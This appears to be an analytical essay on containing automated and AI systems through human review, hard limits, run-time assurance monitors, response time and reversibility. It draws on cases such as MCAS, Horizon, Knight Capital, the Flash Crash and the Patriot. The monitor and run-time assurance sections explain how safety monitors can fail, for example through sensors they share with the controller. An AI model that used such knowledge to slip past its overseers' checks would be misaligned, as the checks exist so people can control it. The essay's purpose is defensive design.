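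The official accounts conflict on whether Boeing tested the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. Boeing told the NTSB, the US accident investigator, that its test sessions covered the full movement and that pilots reassessed the hazard after the 2016 change. The KNKT writes that the tests never considered a scenario in which the stabilizer reached 2.5 degrees. Boeing discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation. Investigators later found in a simulator that the control column was too heavy to move after two activations without a pilot response.

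On the previous Lion Air flight, with the same faulty sensor, a different crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer and flew to their destination. Their captain knew that mechanics had just replaced the sensor, and he had an extra pilot on board who could help. The FAA at first concluded from this flight that an average crew could handle the failure, but the captain's advantages weaken the argument that later pilots should have coped.

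The Ethiopian crew also found the right switches. Switching off the motor stopped the stabilizer but left it where it was, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to stay level. An override that only stops a machine is much weaker than one that also returns it to its earlier position. About half a minute before the crash, the motor seems to have come back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The FAA let the MAX return to service only after Boeing had limited the range and repetition of MCAS, made it compare both sensors and added a monitor:

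| | As delivered | After the redesign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Touches | Horizontal stabilizer | Same |
| Sensors | One | Two; no activation if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Range | Up to 2.5 degrees per activation, wherever the stabilizer already was | Stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft |
| Rate | 0.27 degrees per second | Same |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after each use of the trim switches | Once per high-angle event |
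| Override | Trim switches interrupt it, cutout switches disable it | Same, plus a monitor that shuts down wrong stabilizer commands |

The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This standard seems better than Boeing's original one because it doesn't require pilots to act fast when they are most confused.

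MCAS was narrow, unintelligent and needed very little computation, so it could have qualified for Aguirre's safe harbor on those three grounds. Aviation law would still have applied, but it did not prevent the crashes.

### Automation bias

Aguirre proposes another safe harbor for "passive" systems, which can do very little without direct human involvement. This is plausible if the people involved can tell good advice from bad. They may fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself.

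*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested this in a randomized trial. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians got suggestions without errors, while the rest got suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious clinical mistakes. About 70 percent of the participants chose to look at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

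The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points. If the flawed advice affected only the 70 percent of physicians who looked at it, the 14-point gap implies an effect of about 20 points on them.

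The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice doing harm and how much from good advice helping. An earlier study in *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did compare clinicians with their own baseline. Advice from a systematically biased imaging model cut their accuracy by more than 11 points, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Having the model explain its predictions, a popular remedy, reduced the loss only slightly, to about 9 points.

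Linda Skitka and colleagues found something similar in 1999 with students who monitored simulated flight instruments. Without an automated aid, the students noticed 97 percent of the events they were supposed to catch. With an aid that pointed out most events but missed some, they noticed only 59 percent of the ones it missed, although the instruments showed them just as clearly.

Advice is still less dangerous than direct control. Most of the physicians' answers were still right after bad advice, whereas the 737's stabilizer moved on every MCAS command. Having a person act on the advice also limits the rate of errors, since a doctor can treat only so many patients in a day. But people catch only some of the machine's errors, and a regulator who assumes they catch them all will underestimate the risk.

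### Horizon and the Post Office

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. The software, which used no AI and controlled no machinery, recorded sales and cash and calculated how much money each branch should have.

Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was sometimes wrong. In 2015 the manager of a branch serving Dalmellington in Scotland entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Her accounts now showed £24,000 that did not exist. Fujitsu, which developed Horizon, then found 112 similar duplicates going back to 2010, most of which staff had already corrected.

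Many other shortfalls went uncorrected. The Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, contractually responsible for losses and demanded that they pay. Some used their savings or borrowed from relatives. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data, and some went to prison. In 2019 the High Court ruled that the early versions of Horizon were not "remotely robust". Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that there was a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal.

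Horizon could only put a number in a ledger. Auditors, investigators, prosecutors, magistrates and juries decided how to act on it, and any of them could have stopped a case. But many of them relied on the same number, and subpostmasters couldn't see the records behind it. From 2000, courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, so subpostmasters had to produce that evidence even though they had the least access to the system.

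Misplaced trust in software was only one cause. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and had withheld relevant information from defendants. An honest institution might have ruined far fewer people with the same faulty program. The worst-case loss from an advisory system therefore depends on who acts on its output and what they are entitled to take from others. Horizon could qualify for most of Aguirre's safe harbors, including the one for passive systems, since every prosecution needed a human decision.

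### When human review works

A second opinion helps most when the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the machine. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this. It concerns software flaws, but it applies to any maker and checker. For a case x, let b(x) be the chance that the machine makes an error, and t(x) the chance that the reviewer misses the error if there is one. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is:

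P(escape) = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the machine and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. On easy cases, the machine errs 2 percent of the time and the reviewer misses 10 percent of its errors. On hard cases, these figures are 18 and 70 percent. The averages are 10 and 40 percent, so if the failures were independent, errors would escape in 4 percent of cases. They actually escape in 6.4 percent, because most of the machine's errors occur on hard cases, where the reviewer misses the most. The ratio of the actual rate to the independent one, 1.6, measures how far the review falls short of an independent review.

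Ghanem notes that people who read the machine's output before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. A hospital could therefore have doctors write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This takes longer, and managers will be tempted to drop the step when the AI is nearly always right, which is also when doctors lose practice at catching its mistakes.

Besides independence, reviewers need information that did not come through the machine, enough time to use it and the power to refuse without being punished. Horizon's reviewers mostly lacked such information. A subpostmaster who counted the cash in the drawer had it, but the Post Office treated a mismatch with Horizon's figures as evidence against the subpostmaster rather than the software. An approval button adds very little protection if the person pressing it sees only the recommendation, has a hundred more to review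 and must justify every refusal.

Some advisory systems are safe mainly because an automatic system, rather than the human reviewer, prevents the worst outcome. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) analyzes a design for supplying ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI model predicts whether leaking gas will reach a concentration that can burn within the next 200 seconds and warns the control room, where operators can try to prevent it. If the gas reaches that concentration anyway, an automatic system shuts the operation down. A missed warning then leads to an emergency shutdown, which is expensive but much better than an explosion.

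Flehmig and colleagues worked through this case qualitatively and measured no failure rates. They warn that very reliable AI combined with untrained, inattentive operators can lead to complacency. The shutdown would still work if operators were complacent, as long as it didn't rely on the AI or the AI's sensors. If it shared a sensor with the AI and that sensor read too low, the warning and the shutdown would both fail.

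### Limits, interlocks and run-time assurance

The simplest way to cap a system's authority is a hard limit on its output, enforced by a device that the system can't change. The limit has to cover the total effect of the commands as well as each one. MCAS had a limit on each command, but repeated commands still moved the stabilizer far out of position.

Physical interlocks are stricter, because faulty software can't override them. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software for checks that its predecessor, the Therac-20, had also made in hardware. It gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Investigators later found one of the same errors in the Therac-20, where the hardware interlocks had prevented injuries.

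Fixed limits have to be tight enough for the worst situation, so they can waste much of what a capable controller offers. Run-time assurance allows more freedom. A complex controller, which may be an AI model that nobody can fully test, runs the machine most of the time. A monitor watches it, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the machine gets close to a boundary. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The US Air Force's F-16s have a related system that takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and it has saved about a dozen pilots.

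The method works like this:

1. Engineers define the safe states, such as every position in which a warehouse robot isn't touching a wall.
2. They work out the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.
3. Before each command from the complex controller, the monitor predicts the worst state the machine could be in by the next check.
4. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over.

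A machine that starts in a recoverable state will then always stay in one, whatever the complex controller tries to do. Suppose a robot moves toward a wall at its top speed of 4 meters per second and can brake at 2 meters per second squared. It needs v²/2a = 16/4 = 4 meters to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.4 meters before the next check, so the monitor must apply the brakes once the wall is less than 4.4 meters away.

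This guarantee is strong even though nobody understands the system, because engineers don't have to prove anything about the AI itself. But it holds only if their model of the machine is right. If dust on the floor halves the braking, the same robot hits the wall at about 2.7 meters per second, even though every step of the proof was correct.

The monitor also needs accurate information about the machine's state. MCAS acted to correct a high angle of attack that existed only in a sensor reading, and although it wasn't a run-time monitor, one could fail the same way. A monitor that uses the same sensors as the controller may be wrong in the same way as the controller, which is another example of Ghanem's covariance.

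The guarantee covers only the hazards that the engineers wrote down, so a proof that robots never collide would not rule out a fire in a battery charger. Even a listed hazard can occur, as when three robots collided at Erith although Ocado had designed its routing rule to prevent collisions.

The simple controller also needs a safe state to put the system in. Stopping is safe for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft in flight, and when a power plant disconnects to avoid damage, the rest of the grid loses its support. The relays in Spain were simple devices that took over near a boundary, and they helped spread the blackout by disconnecting the plants they protected. To bound what an AI voltage controller could do in that setting, engineers would have to calculate which states the surrounding grid can recover from, taking into account relays whose settings they often don't know.

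## Time to harm and time for a human to respond, in trading and weapons

An override helps only if somebody uses it before the damage is done. Time to harm is the interval between a system's error and damage that nobody can prevent any longer. Response latency is the time people need to stop the error, and it has four parts. A person can prevent the harm only if:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time to harm

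An operator dealing with a faulty voltage controller has to notice the wrong voltage, work out that the controller is causing it, decide to switch it off, and do so. If those steps take 30, 120, 20 and 10 seconds, the operator needs three minutes. The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after its first large trip, so this operator would have been too late even if diagnosis had taken no time. The action can also be slow to take effect, as when a driver brakes at once but the train may still need a kilometer to stop.

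### Process safety time

Chemical engineers call the right-hand side of the inequality the process safety time. It is the time from a failure in the plant or its control system to the hazardous event, assuming that no safety function acts. The operator has only part of that time to respond, because it starts at the failure and the alarm comes later.

Suppose a tank's level controller fails when the liquid is at 8 meters, and the liquid then rises 5 centimeters a minute. The tank overflows at 10 meters, so the process safety time, from failure to overflow, is 40 minutes. If the alarm sounds at 9 meters, 20 minutes after the failure, and the inlet valve takes a minute to close, the operator has 19 minutes to respond. A lower alarm setting or a smaller pump would give the operator more time.

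Engineers have conventions for how much time a person needs to respond. In chemical plants, a common rule of thumb is to count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard only if the operator has at least 10 minutes to act. In German and British nuclear plants, automatic systems are generally expected to handle the first 30 minutes of a fault without human help.

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests why the half hour matters. They assumed that no control-room crew would diagnose an abnormal event within one minute, and put the chance of failure at about 10 percent after 10 minutes, 1 percent after 20 and 0.1 percent after 30. These figures are rough because they rest largely on expert judgment, but they imply that a designer should assume people will almost never rescue a system that does its damage in under a minute.

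### How long drivers take to retake control

Automated cars provide some of the best measurements of human response, because researchers can safely repeat the same handover in a simulator. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control of a simulated car on a motorway, with no emergency. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of around 4.5 seconds when they had nothing else to do and around 6 when they were reading.

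Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found a shorter average of 2.7 seconds. Many of those experiments put a hazard a few seconds ahead, so the drivers had to be quick. A designer can't rely on the average, because a car moving at 30 meters per second covers about 80 meters in 2.7 seconds and 780 meters in 26 seconds.

UN rules for automated lane-keeping systems, adopted in 2020, normally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over after an alert. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop automatically. The slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have missed that deadline and needed the automatic stop to protect them.

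All these experiments also began with the car's request that the driver take over, which removes most of the detection time. A driver whose car fails without warning has to notice the failure first, and will probably take longer to respond.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its order router, which splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, traded shares that nobody had ordered. The firm lost more than $460 million. The router was ordinary automation, not AI.

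The fault took nine years to build up, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalized the firm:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
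3. In late July 2012 Knight installed code for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders that it had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own.

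Knight could have caught the fault before it lost any money. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had 89 minutes to respond, almost twice as long as the failure lasted. But Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, senior staff quickly saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. They then spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis. The account mixed positions from several sources, and the monitoring program lagged when volume was high and did not display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then ran Power Peg too.

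If the loss grew at a constant rate, it came to 460/45, or about $10.2 million a minute. An earlier stop would then have saved most of the money:

| Router stopped after | Loss | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | None |

The rate of loss almost certainly varied. The faulty trading spread to more servers partway through. Knight also realized its loss on the positions it had accumulated, and larger positions are harder to sell. The first minutes therefore probably cost less than the average. If so, an early stop would have saved even more than the table shows.

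Knight's staff could have disconnected the router before finding the cause of the fault, but the SEC found that the firm had no clear guidance on when to do that. An automatic limit would have been faster. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. A limit that low might also stop trading on some ordinary days, but a $200 million limit would still have cut off the router within about a minute and a half.

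Knight bore most of the loss and merged with another firm the following year, while the damage to others was modest. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent, so some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. One therefore can't assume, when estimating a trading bot's consequence ceiling, that it will trade only what its customers ordered.

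### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss that afternoon. It closed down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The programs involved were again conventional trading algorithms.

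The regulators traced the fall to a fund manager that used an algorithm to sell E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next, or 18,000 if volume doubled.

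High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales, then began selling too. They traded contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The algorithm responded to volume as though it meant there were plenty of buyers, when there were very few.

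At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, as they do when a chain of orders would otherwise push the price too far. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and the price began to rise. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling as the price rose, until 2:51 p.m.

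People can't diagnose much in five seconds. But CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, argues that the pause gave traders and their programs time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this restored balance to the share market that day. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the pause. The timing supports it, though, since the fall had been speeding up until trading stopped.

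The pause covered only one market. At about the same time, buyers for many individual shares disappeared, and some shares traded for a penny, though exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. A pause in one market may therefore not stop a linked market from falling.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too fast. It lengthens the time to harm, so people have time to respond. In June 2010 the SEC approved one for individual stocks. Exchanges had to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). That is long enough for a firm to check whether its program has gone wrong.

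The market-wide circuit breaker halts all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent. It took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and a working group of exchanges and brokers later concluded that it had worked as intended. But those falls were a response to real news, so they provide little evidence of how well a halt contains a software error.

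The main argument against circuit breakers is that they can cause the rush to sell that they are meant to prevent. If traders expect a halt when prices have fallen 7 percent, they have a reason to sell at 6 percent, before they lose the chance. Hui Chen and colleagues showed in a theoretical model that this "magnet effect" lowers prices and makes them more volatile as the threshold gets closer.

In January 2016, Chinese regulators introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5 percent within 13 minutes of the opening, then reached the 7 percent threshold within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulators suspended the rule that evening, after it had been in force for four trading days. The two thresholds were unusually close together, so a wider gap might have worked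 better.

Halts can also interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges automatically halted trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to price funds that contained halted shares, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

Price-based circuit breakers can also miss errors like Knight's. Most of the 154 stocks involved moved by much less than 10 percent in five minutes, while Knight lost millions. A limit on each firm's position would have caught the problem sooner, and it doesn't give other traders a reason to rush to trade before prices reach a threshold. Such a limit seems the better tool for containing a faulty trading bot. Market-wide halts are more useful when many firms' programs react to one another, as they did in 2010.

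### The Vincennes and the Patriot

People can usually stop trading first and work out what went wrong afterwards. Air defense crews often can't pause to investigate, because an incoming missile will hit whether or not they have identified it.

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. They decided to fire four minutes after the plane appeared on radar, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). The ship's Aegis combat system, which was conventional software, correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacker might.

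The software's display may help explain the mistake, because it had no indicator for how fast altitude was changing. The crew had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar systems in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

The system may also have given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one, 4474, for a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Crew members who asked about 4474 would then have received the altitude of the Navy plane, which really was descending. Alternatively, they may have misread the decreasing distance to the airliner as a decreasing altitude.

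By the inequality, the *Vincennes* crew responded in time. They detected the plane, judged it hostile, decided and fired within four minutes, but their judgment was wrong. Responding in time is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The crew's error was also the opposite of automation bias, because they did not use the machine's correct answer.

The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, gave its crews even less time. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents:

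- **23 March.** A Patriot shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. It had classified the plane as a missile of the kind that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the operators had about one minute to decide whether to engage.
- **25 March.** A Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, but nobody was hurt.
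- **2 April.** A Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Several Patriot radars close together had been following the same aircraft, and their overlapping signals produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.

These incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. A human could have intervened each time, but the operators were fairly inexperienced and tended to trust the system. A Defense Science Board task force recommended giving operators more control over firing. Ding doubts that this would have helped much, because even a skilled crew had very little time and almost no information from outside the Patriot system.

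### Normal accidents or bad development

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, treats the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. In *Army of None* (2018), he argues that a Patriot battery is complex enough to surprise its crew and so tightly coupled that the crew can't correct the surprise in time. He thinks testing and training make such accidents rarer but can't eliminate them, and that taking people out of the firing decision makes them worse, because a person can stop the weapon before it does more damage. Scharre has also proposed judging an autonomous weapon by the damage it could do before a human could intervene, which is close to the consequence ceiling.

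Ding argues that many of these faults were known and fixable. The US military usually buys software through a "waterfall" process, in which contractors write the requirements, build the system and let users test it only near the end, when basic changes are too expensive. Testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, and pilots were afraid to fly near it because it locked on to them so often. The Defense Science Board task force was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the Patriot's poor identification of friendly aircraft.

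The clearest example is from 1991, when a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The error in the system's clock grew the longer it ran. After about 100 hours running continuously, the clock was off by a third of a second, so the Patriot looked for the Scud nearly 700 meters from its actual position. Engineers knew about the error and had written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would also have fixed the problem temporarily.

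Besides the two air defense systems, Ding cites the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which hit an oil tanker in 2017 after its crew lost track of which station was steering. Ten sailors died. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own specialists in how people use equipment. By contrast, an Air Force team that worked closely with users repaired its flight-planning software within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission with lower stakes.

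Each account explains some of the evidence better. The false missile track on 2 April looks like a normal accident, as Ding accepts, because it arose from an unexpected interaction between radars. The Tornado and Dhahran cases look more like neglected defects. Ding deliberately chose accidents that other researchers had used to support the older theories, which makes the argument stronger. But three accidents and one success are too few to show how often better development would prevent a shootdown. It is also easier to pick out the important warning afterwards, as with the memos before Three Mile Island.

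The two accounts agree more than they seem to about containment. A better display could have let the *Vincennes* crew reach the right answer in the same four minutes, and the military should fix known defects. But no purchasing reform gives a Patriot crew more than a minute to check a classification. When that isn't enough time, the worst case depends on what the weapon can reach and how many times it can fire before someone turns it off.

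### Policy on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the department's summary. It does not apply to some systems, including mines and cyber capabilities.

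The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems target equipment and not people. Patriot and Aegis provide this kind of defense. The directive thus relaxes its review where people have the least time to step in, presumably because a slow defense would be useless there.

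The review may have had little effect. Breaking Defense reports that no weapon had been required to go through it as of 2019, and that the deputy secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revised directive for keeping such waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update to the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department does not appear to have published one as of early December. A defense official told NOTUS that the directive keeps a human "in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities, but that seems to conflict with the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points to wider disagreement about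 what the term covers.

Congress may write some of the policy into law. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June 2026 emphasizes human judgment and responsibility, but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would require human judgment in planning attacks, but does not define how much judgment is required or how much time a person must be given to exercise it.

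The U.S. military is expanding its use of these systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and an internal Pentagon memo sets deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

International talks have moved slowly. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The resulting rules could be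 binding or voluntary.

The International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons within a year. Since 2021 it has also recommended limits on the duration, area and scale of their military use, so that people can supervise the weapons and switch them off in time. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute warns that, unlike nuclear weapons, some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or build. If she is right, limits on government use would not cover many of the people who could get them.

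### When delay defeats the purpose

A five-minute halt costs a trading firm some profit, but the firm can usually trade again afterwards. The same halt could be fatal for a ship under attack. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 meters per second arrives 83 seconds after it comes into view 25 kilometers away.

In May 1987, the year before the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, an Iraqi jet fired two such missiles at the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, but the crew had left it on standby, and it did not fire.

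An example with invented numbers shows that a human check can either save or lose lives overall. Suppose a defensive system identifies 100 objects as incoming missiles, but 10 are friendly aircraft. A 20-second check by a person would save 8 of the 10 aircraft but let through 5 missiles that the system would otherwise have stopped. If each aircraft carries two people, like the Tornado, and each missile kills 28, as at Dhahran, the check saves 16 lives but leads to 140 deaths. If the aircraft are airliners with 290 people on board, it saves 2,320 lives and leads to the same 140 deaths.

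The right delay therefore depends on what other aircraft are nearby, so the same ship may need different settings in the open ocean and under a civilian air route. Commanders can set some limits hours in advance, when they have time to think. They can restrict a system to certain areas, keep it from firing into air corridors, or allow it to engage only objects that move faster than any aircraft. These limits add no delay during an attack, but they work only if the system classifies and locates its targets correctly. For example, a speed limit would not have saved the F/A-18 if the Patriot had applied it to the false missile track its own radars had generated.

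## Which errors can be undone, with payment systems as the test

People need less time to respond to an error if they can repair the damage afterwards. Nothing could bring back the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, but a shop that charges a customer twice can refund the second payment a week later. Four questions help to separate such cases:

- **Can anyone restore the earlier state?** An operator can return a voltage setting to its old value, but that won't repair a transformer that the wrong setting burnt out.
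- **How fast?** Spain restored nearly all of its electricity within a day, while rebuilding a burnt warehouse can take years.
- **At what cost?** Lawyers, overtime and spare parts may cost more than the original error.
- **Does the chance of recovery fall with time?** A bank can freeze stolen money only until the thief moves it on.

Payment systems are a good test because the same mistake, sending money to the wrong account, is easy to undo in some of them and nearly impossible in others. Banks also record amounts and times, so one can see how much money came back and when.

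### Expected loss with recovery

Let p be the probability of an error, L the amount at stake, r the fraction that people can recover and K the cost of trying. Then:

expected loss = p × [(1 − r) × L + K]

Suppose two payment programs each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending £1 million to the wrong account. The first program pays only a company's own subsidiaries, so the company would recover 98 percent at a cost of £5,000. The second pays strangers abroad, and the company would recover 5 percent at a cost of £50,000.

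- Reversible: 0.001 × (0.02 × £1,000,000 + £5,000) = £25
- Irreversible: 0.001 × (0.95 × £1,000,000 + £50,000) = £1,000

The errors are equally large and equally likely, but the second costs 40 times as much on average.

r depends on when the recovery starts. If r begins at 100 percent and halves every six hours, it falls to about 6 percent after a day. It may also depend on whether the recipient agrees to return the money. An estimate of the consequence ceiling should therefore count only recoveries that the operator can carry out alone, just as insurers assume that sprinklers fail when they estimate a worst-case loss.

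### The value of waiting

Economists have a further argument for caution that holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how much it is worth preserved. Since development is permanent and a preserved wilderness can still be developed later, waiting has an extra value, called quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

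The same reasoning applies to a bank deciding whether to release a payment. Suppose the bank earns £2,000 if the payment is genuine and loses £100,000 if it is fraudulent, and the chance of fraud is 1 percent. Waiting a day costs £100 and lets the bank find out for certain whether the payment is fraudulent.

- Release now: 0.99 × £2,000 − 0.01 × £100,000 = £980
- Wait a day, then release only if genuine: 0.99 × £2,000 − £100 = £1,880

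Releasing the payment at once looks profitable, so a bank that never considered waiting would do it and make £900 less on average than if it had waited. If the bank could recall a fraudulent payment the next day for £100, releasing at once would be worth £1,979, which is more than waiting would be worth.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the decision. A bank that holds a payment for a day without calling the customer may learn nothing. Sometimes acting is the only way to get the information, and then a small trial, such as sending £1 first and asking whether it arrived, is better than a delay.

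### How a payment becomes final

A payment between banks goes through several stages:

1. **Messaging.** The payer's bank sends an instruction, often over SWIFT, a network that more than 11,000 financial institutions use. The message itself moves no money.
2. **Clearing.** The banks or a clearing house check the instructions, match them up and sometimes offset them. If one bank owes another €100 million and is owed €90 million, only €10 million has to move.
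3. **Settlement.** The central bank, or another institution where both banks hold accounts, debits one and credits the other.
4. **Finality.** From a moment that the system's rules define, nobody can revoke the transfer.

Lawmakers protect finality because banks can fail during the day. Suppose bank A pays bank B €100 million, B uses the money to pay bank C, and A goes bankrupt that afternoon. If A's liquidator could take back the first payment, B might be unable to cover the second, and C might already have passed the money on. Some countries once had "zero-hour" rules, which dated a bankruptcy from midnight and so cancelled payments the bank had made earlier that day. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 ended this for the payment systems it covers.

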